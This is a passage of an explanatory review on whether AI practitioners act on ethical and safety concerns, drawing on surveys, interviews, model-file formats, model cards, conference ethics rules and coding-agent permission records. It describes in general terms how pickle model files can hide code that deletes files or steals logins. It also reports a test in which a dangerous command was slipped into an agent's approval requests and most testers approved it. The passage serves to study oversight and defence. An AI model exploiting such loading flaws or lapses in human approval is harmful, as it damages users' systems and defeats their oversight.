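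Of the 414, 307 had experience of developing AI. When the team asked how often they considered ethics principles such as privacy and fairness in their work, 68% answered "always" or "often". Fewer reported particular precautions:

- 60% of the developers and data scientists said that they evaluated their models' results to reduce bias.
- 44% said that they regularly audited and tested for it.
- 28% used algorithms designed to take bias into account.
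- 52% of managers said that their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics rules.

This fits the earlier argument that concern changes easy behaviour more readily than behaviour that takes a lot of effort, because considering a principle takes almost none. But people also give more positive answers to vague questions than to specific ones. Even a fairly specific question left room for interpretation. Of 107 developers, 64.5% said their company assessed the risks and impacts of its products, and one explained that this meant "peer reviews". Developers could have answered yes whether their company did ordinary checks of colleagues' code or a month of adversarial testing.

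People's jobs seemed to affect how often they considered ethics principles more than how familiar they were with them. Differences between roles accounted for 15.5% of the variation in how often people considered the principles, but about 3% of the variation in familiarity. Years of experience made no detectable difference to how often people considered them. People who were more familiar with AI laws and standards did so more often, with each extra point on a five-point familiarity scale going with about a third of a point more on the scale for considering ethics. As with Field's correlation, this could mean that rules change behaviour, or that people who already care about ethics read the rules.

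Security gets little attention in these surveys. Baldwin and colleagues' sample included only 13 security and privacy specialists with experience of AI development, who mostly relied on traditional measures such as encryption and access control. Neither measure stops a model from following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, though access control can limit the damage. Thirteen specialists are too few to show how common better defences are.

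Concern about risk does limit how some companies use AI. Among respondents with no experience of developing AI, 45% said that worries about privacy and security limited their company's use of it. Deciding not to use AI is a large change in behaviour, and a survey of people who build AI would miss it. Practitioners may look unresponsive to risk partly because some of the organisations that respond most strongly to it never employed AI practitioners.

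Start-ups that did build AI also reported some expensive decisions. In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed founders and executives of 225 AI start-ups between January and March 2021, before ChatGPT was released, with a response rate of 6%. Of the 160 firms with detailed results, 93 had written ethics principles, and the researchers asked these firms what they had done because of those principles.

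| Decision attributed to the principles | Firms | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

More than half of the firms with principles had taken at least one of these steps. If the executives answered accurately, the principles influenced some of their firms' decisions, and this is the strongest survey evidence that ethics policies can change what AI companies do. However, Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that the firms might have made the same decisions without any principles. They also asked only firms that had principles, so we can't tell how many of the others turned down a dubious customer or discarded doubtful data.

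Start-ups with certain ties to outsiders were more likely to make sacrifices. Those that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business on principle. Those that had already changed their staffing or deleted data to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. Funding from investors made little difference. A demanding partner or regulator may have pushed these firms to act, as the theory of decoupling would suggest when outsiders can check the work. Or large companies may prefer to work with start-ups that are already careful.

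### The claim that 82% stay silent

Some practitioners' concerns may never reach a decision because they don't voice them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing company shares.

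The 82% figure should carry very little weight. It is unclear how many people answered, what their jobs were or how the agency found them. The figure could therefore describe the whole industry or only people with a grievance. A marketing agency also benefits from publishing a number that attracts attention.

Even a better sample would not support the headline, because the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. An engineer who let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy would count as silent, just like one who hid a dangerous fault. So would someone who had stayed silent once in their career but spoken up a dozen times. The survey doesn't show how often safety concerns go unspoken, or whether anyone would have acted on them.

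The answers about a pause raise further doubt about who took part. Of the agency's respondents, 72% said they would personally support a pause on AI capability, about twice the share of AI Impacts respondents who preferred slower progress in 2023. A pause is more drastic than a slowdown, so it would normally get less support. Opinion may have shifted a long way in three years, or the agency may have reached an unusually worried group.

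### Why surveys can't measure the gap

Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but only 15% of the people invited responded, so those who reported this view were about 6% of everyone invited. The true share would be 6% if no nonrespondents shared the view and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much. Fewer than 4% of the people UCL invited answered the question about their main worry, so the 3.4% figure calls for at least as much caution. Both surveys recruited from recent publications, so they probably also missed people who had left AI because it frightened them.

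Surveys that rely on self-report are less reliable about what people do than about what they think. The engineers who overestimated their time on testing had no obvious reason to lie, but people asked about ethics do have a reason, because most want to appear responsible. Neither Baldwin and colleagues nor Bessen and colleagues report checking their figures against code, test logs or company records.

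Many questions about concern also don't mention any action a practitioner could take. GovAI's *New Survey* instead asked experts whether they agreed with specific safety practices for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But experts who agree that a company should adopt a practice may not follow it themselves.

None of these surveys shows whether more worried practitioners take more precautions. Baldwin and colleagues came closest by asking the same people about the risks they saw and the precautions they took, but they compared the precautions by role and region instead of by strength of concern. Researchers could learn more by asking engineers how likely their product is to leak customer data and how many of their last five releases they tested for leaks, then checking the second answer against the release records.

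## What practitioners report from inside companies

Interviews and workplace observation can show more than a survey can about what follows when an engineer has a concern. A researcher can ask whom the engineer told, how her manager responded and what happened to the release, but the samples are small.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews (with 27 people on average), 28 used surveys, and 26 ran workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of what researchers know about responsible AI in companies therefore comes from what practitioners chose to tell them. Few of the studies focus on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier labs, where the pressures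 may differ.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met its criteria. Microsoft sells AI products and created Fairlearn, one of the fairness toolkits whose growing use the review counts as progress. This is a reason for some caution about the progress the review reports. That caution applies less to its finding that companies give this work too few staff and too little time, since the finding reflects poorly on large technology companies.

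### More people do the work, but other work comes first

Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or transparency as part of their job. Some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even practitioners without responsible AI (RAI) duties could explain why RAI mattered. Companies have created posts for RAI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Few practitioners knew fairness toolkits before 2022, but more recent studies describe people using them to audit products. Some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation of how their models behave.

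Most of these comparisons involve different people at different times, so a change in whom researchers recruited could explain part of the trend. One study in the review avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too thought AI ethics had come to matter more, but this was their impression of the mood around them, which is weak evidence of what they built. The new jobs are stronger evidence of change, because companies have to pay for them.

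More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies rank responsible AI work below other AI development. Managers assign engineers to the model first, which leaves few people to test it for bias or explain its decisions. Leaders often resist when staff ask for money or a later launch. Start-ups, which may be struggling to survive, find it even harder to prioritize this work.

The count measures how often the complaint comes up in research. It doesn't measure how many companies deserve it. People who work on RAI will tend to say that it needs more resources. Still, the complaint has persisted for six years, and people outside RAI roles make it too. It is also compatible with the progress, because a company that hires its first five RAI specialists in the same year as 500 other engineers has more people working on RAI than before, but may have fewer for each product.

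### Launch dates and performance reviews

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the clearest account of how responsible AI loses priority to other work. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

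According to the interviewees, product teams mostly liked their suggestions and seldom opposed them openly. The teams said they wanted to help but had no time before the launch. Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money for work such as replacing a flawed dataset. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the release. Reviews at the design stage went much better because teams could still change direction easily.

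Performance measures added to the pressure. Teams' evaluations and people's promotions depended on a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users. At one company that made its money from user engagement, an intern's job was to show whether slowing the product down in places would make it more responsible. To justify the change, his team had to prove that the company would lose more money without it than with it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, so the product stayed as it was.

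This kind of accounting puts the engineer in the invented case at a further disadvantage. Her team's figures would include her two-day delay but not a leak she prevented.

Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. People without formal power rely on knowing whom to ask, and each reorganisation could end relationships they had spent months building.

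### Who owns the problem, and who can stop a release

Some product teams saw ethics as someone else's problem and tried to pass all of it to the ethics specialist. This was often impractical because the product team was the one that understood the model. Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a large company for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director in that part told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team, since each product team had its own standards and launches went through review.

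Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies contribute to one product. A firm that builds on another company's model may know little about how that company trained it, and the model's developer may never see how the firm's customers use it. One company may also need personal data that another holds to check the finished product for bias. Deng and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more firms build on other companies' generative models.

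Even someone clearly responsible for a problem may lack the power to fix it. The interviewees wanted leaders to make early reviews compulsory and to let ethics staff require changes before a launch. Without that authority, they relied on diplomacy. They found out who had influence in a team, looked for allies among middle managers and avoided messaging engineers too often. Teams that showed no interest sometimes got no help, so how much scrutiny a product received depended partly on who was building it.

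A manager can also refuse, as in the earlier case of the employee-tracking app, and practitioners have even less control over some other decisions. All Tech Is Human argues in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that an engineer can reduce a model's discriminatory outputs but can't change a business model that puts engagement ahead of accuracy. An engineer worried about that business model could run every test available to her without addressing the cause of her concern.

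Raising a problem can also be risky for the person who raises it. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected that if a serious fault appeared near a launch, he would have to tell the team to cancel the launch or become a whistleblower, without protection or enough seniority to do either. Another said arguing loudly for more caution was risky because nothing in the normal process provided for it. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

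Four of the 25 participants refused to be recorded. The people with the most to fear may have declined to take part, which would make the risk look smaller than it is. But people who had left after a dispute were freer to talk than those who had stayed and got their way, which would make the risk look larger.

### Which test to run

An engineer with time and authority still has to choose a test. When ethics specialists recommended fairness toolkits, engineers would ask what score their model had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often nobody could tell them, because the question was unsettled in both law and research.

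Part of the difficulty is that fairness measures can give conflicting results. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, that 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified, and that a model selects exactly the qualified people. "Equal opportunity" compares the share of qualified people selected from each group. The model passes because it selects 100% of them in both. "Disparate impact" compares the share of all applicants selected from each group, which is 25% of the women and 50% of the men. The women's rate is half the men's, so the model falls well short of an 80% threshold. A toolkit can calculate both numbers but can't determine which one matters for this job, because that depends on the law and on why fewer of the women count as qualified.

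More than 120 papers in Deng and colleagues' review report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for responsible AI work. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each was for, then used some of the results to justify their model. In another, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because a model can infer sex from other details. Both groups had acted on their concern, and both would count as successes if success were measured by whether they had used a fairness tool.

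Generative AI makes the choice harder still. A hiring model gives a score that a team can compare across groups, whereas a chatbot can produce almost any text for almost anyone, and practitioners struggle to say what a fair answer would be. Company guidance often doesn't help. In more than 100 of the papers, researchers found that RAI tools and policies were too general for the product or stage of work involved.

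### "There are no responsible AI concerns for this project"

Some practitioners don't look for a test because they see nothing to test for. Nahar and colleagues found this in the organisation they observed in 2023, which had put real effort into responsible AI. Its governance team had written templates, workflows and training material, coached data scientists one to one, and brought in outside experts, including the researchers.

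The researchers sat in on three meetings of the governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. In the project meetings the governance team was invited to, responsible AI (RAI) came up once, in passing. Teams treated it as a small risk compared with missing a client's deadline. When the researchers asked one data scientist directly about RAI concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

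The researchers suspected that news stories had taught people to think of responsible AI as a matter of race and gender, so that a team whose project involved neither would overlook privacy and safety too. This was a guess, and the study covered one organisation. The researchers observed only meetings and working sessions, so they would have missed a conversation about risk at someone's desk.

The group had planned to improve the templates, but what they saw led them to try to make people care about the questions instead. They built a system on GPT-4o that takes a description of a practitioner's product and writes short stories about harm it might cause. The system lists people the product could affect, including some whom developers tend to forget, and pairs them with types of harm. It writes a story for each pair, rewrites the predictable ones, keeps some of the most unusual, adds detail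 and picks the two most severe. In one example, a maintenance system delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who relies on it.

To test these "sticky stories", the researchers recruited 29 practitioners from outside the organisation, most of whom didn't give RAI high priority. Each looked for possible harms in a project of their own, using questions from Microsoft's RAI assessment form. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length, which the same language model had written from a simple prompt.

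| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The paper's introduction reports a tenfold increase in time, but the detailed results show a smaller one. People with sticky stories spent about three times as long as they had on their first task, and twice as long as people with ordinary stories. Time is also an ambiguous measure, because participants spent some of it reading and thinking aloud for the researchers. One participant asked for three extra stories and took 31 minutes.

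The new categories of harm are better evidence that people noticed more. One participant, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing, believing that the social harms in that field were very low. After reading the stories, the same person accepted that a coding tool could work badly for projects not written in English. The stories made little difference to the five participants who already championed responsible AI, as one would expect if the others had been missing something these five already saw.

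Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six from the sticky-story group said they had changed how they worked, such as by recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking training data for safety. None of the three from the other group reported a concrete change. This is encouraging, but people who had changed something had more reason to reply, and nobody checked the changes they reported.

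The researchers also didn't test the stories in the organisation where they had watched the meetings. Participants had set aside an hour, were paid $35 and had a facilitator, so they weren't under the deadline pressure that dominated those meetings. The study gives good evidence that a vivid, relevant example can make an indifferent practitioner notice a problem, but it doesn't show whether that person would then get two days to deal with it.

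### Whether engineers care and can't act

A study at the University of Manchester reached a very different diagnosis. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They found that the engineers knew about the harms and wanted to prevent them, but could not. The study calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and attributes it to five conditions:

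- Engineers work far from the people who use the product.
- Tools and checklists take the place of judgement.
- Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

One engineer thought all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), Vlasceanu concludes that raising a concern hurts people professionally, and that training individual engineers harder won't make a difference.

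The interviews support the first of these conclusions better than the second. Engineers can report what happened when they or their colleagues spoke up, but they haven't seen what more training would have done. Those explaining to a researcher why they didn't act also have a motive to blame the company. The study lists a lack of training among its five conditions, although its remedy is to bring people from other disciplines into the team. The sticky stories also changed what practitioners noticed, even though nothing about their employers had changed.

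The Manchester findings suggest another explanation for the quiet project meetings, however. A data scientist who is worried but expects to suffer for saying so would also keep silent, and might tell a visiting researcher that there was nothing to discuss. To an observer, this caution would look like indifference. But participants in the experiment worked through the questions away from their colleagues, and many still expressed surprise at the harms they read about, so at least some of them had not thought of these problems. The Manchester team plans a larger survey, which could show how common each reason for silence is.

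In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) object to treating this as a single gap between what people believe and what they do. They interviewed 14 people who develop, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Almost everyone in that field has a strong ethical purpose, so a lack of commitment can't explain much. Concerns still disappeared at four different points.

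- Some people never saw the problem. An investigator who combined visa, travel and financial records had nothing to add when the researchers asked about racial profiling.
- Others saw it and gave it less weight than something else. A developer of software that rates companies' suppliers said that revenue had to come first.
- Some wanted to act but had no means, or thought that the duty belonged to others. One developer wanted to spend time among the future users of a forced-labour tool, but the fellowship provided no resources or mandate for it. Another held that ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology.
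- In other cases the concern did influence a design that then went nowhere. Some tools ended when the staff who looked after them left.

Each point needs a different remedy. Stories might help the investigator but not the developer on the fellowship, who already knew what was missing.

The interviews also show that the same purpose can lead to opposite design choices. One participant's organisation built a support chatbot on the assumption that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. It has no accounts, doesn't collect users' IP addresses, and includes a quick-exit button. Another participant, who searched the dark web for evidence of exploitation, wanted as much personal data as possible because such data helps find victims. The second participant's ethics drove this work, though an outsider who counted privacy safeguards would conclude that they had no effect on it.

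This is a good reason to specify the concern before measuring the gap, but the gap still exists. The developer on the fellowship recognised a problem, thought it important and couldn't deal with it, which is what people ordinarily mean by failing to put a principle into practice. A sample of fourteen people in one unusual field is too small and narrow to show how often that happens, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts without watching them work.

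One team in the study did act on its judgement. It was building a tool for workers who might be victims of exploitation, and frontline staff wanted the tool to store photographs so they could tell apart people with similar names. The developers decided the risk to workers was too great and left the photographs out. One developer credited the team's careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute, which few companies offer.

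### How far the law has taken privacy

Privacy has had strong laws behind it for years, so it is a useful test of whether outside pressure can make up for these weaknesses. Four surveys in Deng and colleagues' review compared how practitioners rank responsible AI topics, and privacy came first in all four. Practitioners in Europe often attribute their awareness of privacy to the GDPR.

*I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 practitioners about privacy in consumer AI products. The interviews showed that regulations and company policies guided their work, and that they had little motivation to go beyond the minimum. Few knew about the privacy intrusions specific to AI, and their tools generally didn't address them. For example, a team could get consent for every purchase record it stores and delete each one on schedule, but still release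 a model that guesses from someone's shopping that she is pregnant.

Security may be following the same course, since the few specialists in the earlier survey of AI ethics practices also relied mostly on routines from ordinary software development.

The law has evidently made privacy part of normal work, which persuasion alone has not done for most other responsible AI topics. It has also shaped how far practitioners go in addressing risks, and someone who fully complies with a rule written for last decade's risks can still miss new ones.

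### What persuades companies to support the work

Practitioners in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed named four things that might win more support from their teams or leaders. These are the practitioners' own judgements of what works, and few researchers have tested them.

The most direct remedy is to reduce the effort involved. Practitioners want tools that fit into the steps they already follow and that explain what a result means and what to do next. Some of the ethics specialists whom Ali and colleagues interviewed focused on making automated checks as easy as possible to run, because more teams then used them. This helps in the many cases where people are willing but short of time. But easy tools can also let people produce numbers they don't understand, as happened with the fairness toolkits.

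Customer demand gives a company an immediate reason to pay for work on AI risk. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it. But customers have to know what to ask for, and people who are affected by a system but don't buy it, such as job applicants, don't have this influence.

Regulation was a powerful argument inside companies, and the prospect of a law could prompt action before anyone enforced it. Firms wrote policies, hired staff and set up reviews because they expected scrutiny. The argument was most effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments, which already had managers' attention.

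Practitioners can still argue that responsible AI protects long-term profit and reputation. One specialist told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered to help them make a better product instead. That is sensible when making a product fairer also makes it better. For example, a speech-recognition system that fails on some accents is unfair as well as defective, and fixing it may bring in customers. The approach fails when the harmful feature is the profitable one, as the intern found when he tried to justify slowing down an engaging product.

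Practitioners in many studies warned that justifying ethics work by its profits tends to produce superficial compliance. Some companies adopted fairness tools for public relations without addressing the underlying harm, and others acted ethically only when it suited the business. A manager who accepts a safety test only because it protects the brand has no reason to keep it once the brand seems safe, or to run it where nobody outside the company would notice a failure.

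Regulation can have the same result if it rewards paperwork. Deng and colleagues cite research on anti-discrimination law that found employers set up formal procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith even where treatment of staff had not changed. They suggest that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. An inspector would then ask the engineer's team what it changed after the test, as well as whether it had filed a report.

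## What public records show machine-learning developers doing

Some of what machine-learning developers do is already on record. Developers who share a model choose a file format and write notes about the model, researchers attach ethics statements to their papers, and makers of AI coding tools log which commands their users approve. These records cover shared models and published papers far better than companies' private code.

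### Model files that can run hidden code

A trained model consists mainly of a large set of numbers called weights. Developers usually share a model by saving it to a file and uploading it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. For years the most common file format was pickle, which is built into the programming language Python.

A pickle file is a small program. Python rebuilds the saved object by running the file's instructions in order, and some of these import a function and call it. A harmless file might call a function that arranges numbers into a table, but an attacker can substitute one that runs any command on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a model file with a few extra instructions at the front that delete all the user's files as soon as the model loads. *PickleBall*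 (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites public warnings about pickle that go back to 2011, and real models on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

Hugging Face released a replacement called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains an index that gives the name and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions, so loading it can't run hidden code. After an outside security audit, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that three AI organisations planned to switch to the format. Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*.

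PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has a restricted loader that still reads pickle files but allows them to call only a short list of approved functions. At first, developers had to turn this protection on themselves. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that it would be on by default from version 2.6.

### How many models still use pickle

Ten times between 2023 and March 2025, Kellas and colleagues recorded the file formats in Hugging Face repositories (public folders that hold models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last count, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. The researchers also found that 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. These companies employ many security specialists, so ignorance of the risk probably doesn't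 explain all of these cases.

Downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising two and a half years after the release of safetensors. Most of those downloads, about 1.7 billion a month, came from repositories that held both formats. The count doesn't show which file people loaded, so it overstates how many took the risk of loading a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

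Pickle files appear to be much less common in newer models. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The earlier figure of 45% included older models, so the difference doesn't show that use fell that much in a year. But the newer figure suggests that most developers who publish a popular model today avoid the unsafe format.

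A third figure seems to contradict this. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites earlier research that found safetensors in only 6.6% of models. That figure covers all models, not just the popular ones, which matter more for the risk to users. A model without safetensors may also use another format that isn't pickle.

### Who made the switch

Much of the early move to safetensors took developers little effort. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that predated the format and that their owners were still updating in 2024. About 400 had added a safetensors file. In 95.7% of the 418 updates that added one, the owner had accepted a conversion prepared by Hugging Face's automatic tool. Of these repositories, 98.7% also kept the old file, so anyone who still loads it is no safer than before.

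The tool had sent about 43,600 proposed conversions to some 35,000 repositories. Owners accepted 13.9% of them and left 83.5% open. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93% of the proposals they made. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Owners may have left proposals open for reasons other than indifference to security. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received proposals they hadn't requested, and some had probably abandoned their projects. In the few discussions that Casey and colleagues could read, developers hesitated because they wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported that it crashed, failed to load or performed worse.

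Developers' reasons for accepting safetensors are just as hard to infer. One developer said the point of the format was "not so much" the precaution, since the files load much faster. His repository would look the same as that of someone who had switched out of fear of an attack. Unlike most preventive innovations, safetensors offers an immediate benefit, even to people who don't care about safety.

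PyTorch's new default applied to everyone who upgraded and had not chosen a loader setting, including people who had never heard of the problem. It also stopped some older models from loading. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader couldn't open, while the other 84.6% could have the protection without any changes.

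Some developers responded to the broken models by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables it because its own models need functions outside the approved list. In March, *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025) changed two lines of a text-to-speech library to restore unrestricted loading so that it would work with the new PyTorch. Such a change also affects the library's users, who may never learn that someone else made the choice for them. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they do show that a safe default lasts only where people can keep working without frequent exceptions.

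Developers pay attention to the risk of loading a shared model when that risk is visible to them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) asked 62 people how comfortable they would be running scripts that load a shared model. Two scripts were identical except that one turned on a setting called "safe mode". Average comfort was 7.8 out of 10 with the setting on and 4.5 with it off. Some of that confidence may come from the name alone, and a person who trusts the name has less reason to check where the model came from.

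### What developers leave out of model cards

Hugging Face encourages developers to publish a model card, a document that explains what a model is for, how they trained it and where it fails. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), the most extensive study of these cards, analysed about 32,000 of them. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least consistently. Models with more downloads had longer cards, but this doesn't show that good cards attract users, since well-funded teams tend to have both popular models and time to describe them.

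Other counts vary with the choice of models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that 60% of models had no documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards for many different types of model and found them much fuller:

| Topic | Share of the 100 cards that covered it |
|---|---|
| Model architecture, evaluation metrics, computing needs | Over 90% |
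| Uses that the model isn't suitable for | About 60% |
| Interpretability (how to understand why the model gives an answer) | About 20% |

The high figure for evaluation doesn't prove that developers have improved since Liang and colleagues' study, because the sample was small and included only models with cards, which many models lack. Both studies show that developers document some topics much more than others. A team already knows how it trained its model and how much computing power it used, so writing this down takes minutes. Describing where the model fails may require new tests, and the results could deter users.

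### Whether a template improves the content

Hugging Face provides a model card template with headings and prompts. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), for which four people checked 500 models by hand, lists 39 separate items in the template. Someone who publishes a model in their spare time could easily copy the headings without filling them in.

Many developers appear to keep the standard headings of a model card without filling in the sections properly. *The State of Documentation Practices* compared each section's heading with the text below it in a sample of 378 model cards. The section on intended use was empty in 31% of the cards, and the one on training data in 30%. In 22%, the section on model details contained something that belonged elsewhere. A count of headings would have treated all of these sections as documentation. Ethical considerations rarely appeared under any heading.

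So a template makes it easy to produce a card that looks complete. It may also improve the content, for example by reminding a conscientious developer to mention a limitation, but these counts can't show whether it does. To test that, researchers could give the template to a randomly chosen group of developers, then have someone judge all the cards without knowing who had received it.

Tools that write model cards automatically are likely to widen the gap between the number of cards and their quality. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to write cards from material that developers had already published. Considerably more sections came out empty when the research paper about a model was withheld. Such a tool can save a busy team the work of collecting what it knows, but it can't supply results for bias tests that nobody ran.

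Even an accurate, complete model card doesn't change the model. A developer can truthfully write that a speech-recognition model performs badly on some accents and then release it anyway. The card helps if a customer reads it and picks another model, or if writing it embarrasses the team into fixing the fault. A count of completed sections wouldn't show whether either had happened.

### When a conference required ethics statements

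In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every submitted paper to include a statement about the work's broader impact, including possible harm to society. Comparing papers from before and after gives a rough test of the rule's effect. Few researchers had previously written such statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) mentions one NeurIPS paper from 2019 with a similar closing statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collects 1,898 statements from 2020.

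The rule plainly changed what researchers wrote, but it is less clear how much thought they put into the statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* analysed 300 of them and found that they differed in how specific and certain they sounded and whether they described good or bad effects. Authors discussed privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. Others wrote about their method's efficiency or robustness, which they might well have covered in an ordinary technical section. The conference had given them little guidance and let theorists say they foresaw no impact on society. *AI Ethics Statements* concluded that a requirement like this needs better incentives and clearer expectations.

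Authors had little incentive to write a good impact statement because a poor one could not get a paper rejected by itself. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a separate, stronger check. Reviewers could flag a paper over ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers the advisers received, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove a problematic dataset.

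Eleven papers is a tiny number beside 1,898 statements, but these are the cases where the public record most clearly shows a consequence. A revised statement might be only a change of wording, while removing a dataset changes the research itself. The researchers who did this would otherwise have lost a place at a major conference. Requiring them only to fill in a form would not have created the same pressure. Still, a review that stops so few papers can't have much direct effect on a whole field. It may have had more indirect effect if researchers dropped doubtful projects because they expected trouble, but the public record doesn't include papers that were never submitted.

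In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Among other things, authors now report whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society, and they can answer "no" or "not applicable". This takes less effort and leaves researchers much less to study. Researchers could test whether the habit had stuck by counting how many authors kept writing a full statement after it became optional, but that would measure only what authors wrote. To find out whether the original requirement affected which projects authors chose, researchers would need to compare NeurIPS authors' later work with that of similar researchers who published elsewhere.

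### How developers supervise AI coding agents

Records from coding agents are newer and much more detailed. These systems write software and run commands on the developer's computer, so a mistake can delete files or publish private data. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most widely used. Until August 2026, by default it waited for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file.

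Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people responded to these requests:

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| Plans for a piece of work that users rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission requests turned off | 25% |
| Users who had ever turned requests off, or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands | 62% |
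| Active command-line users with their own rule approving some system commands in advance (June 2026) | 49.5% |

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. Many of the rules in the last row were extremely broad. For example, a developer tired of approving Python scripts might allow all of them, which lets the agent do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger.

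Users who approve 97% of requests aren't necessarily careless. If only one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, an attentive person would approve 99%. Most of what agents do is fairly harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that only 0.8% of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built were irreversible. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that developers examine what an agent proposes when a decision seems worth their time.

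To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one of its requests for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so repetition probably makes people less attentive. Developers working on a real product may be more careful, since the testers had none of their own files at stake, but they would have to be several times more careful for the requests to give much protection.

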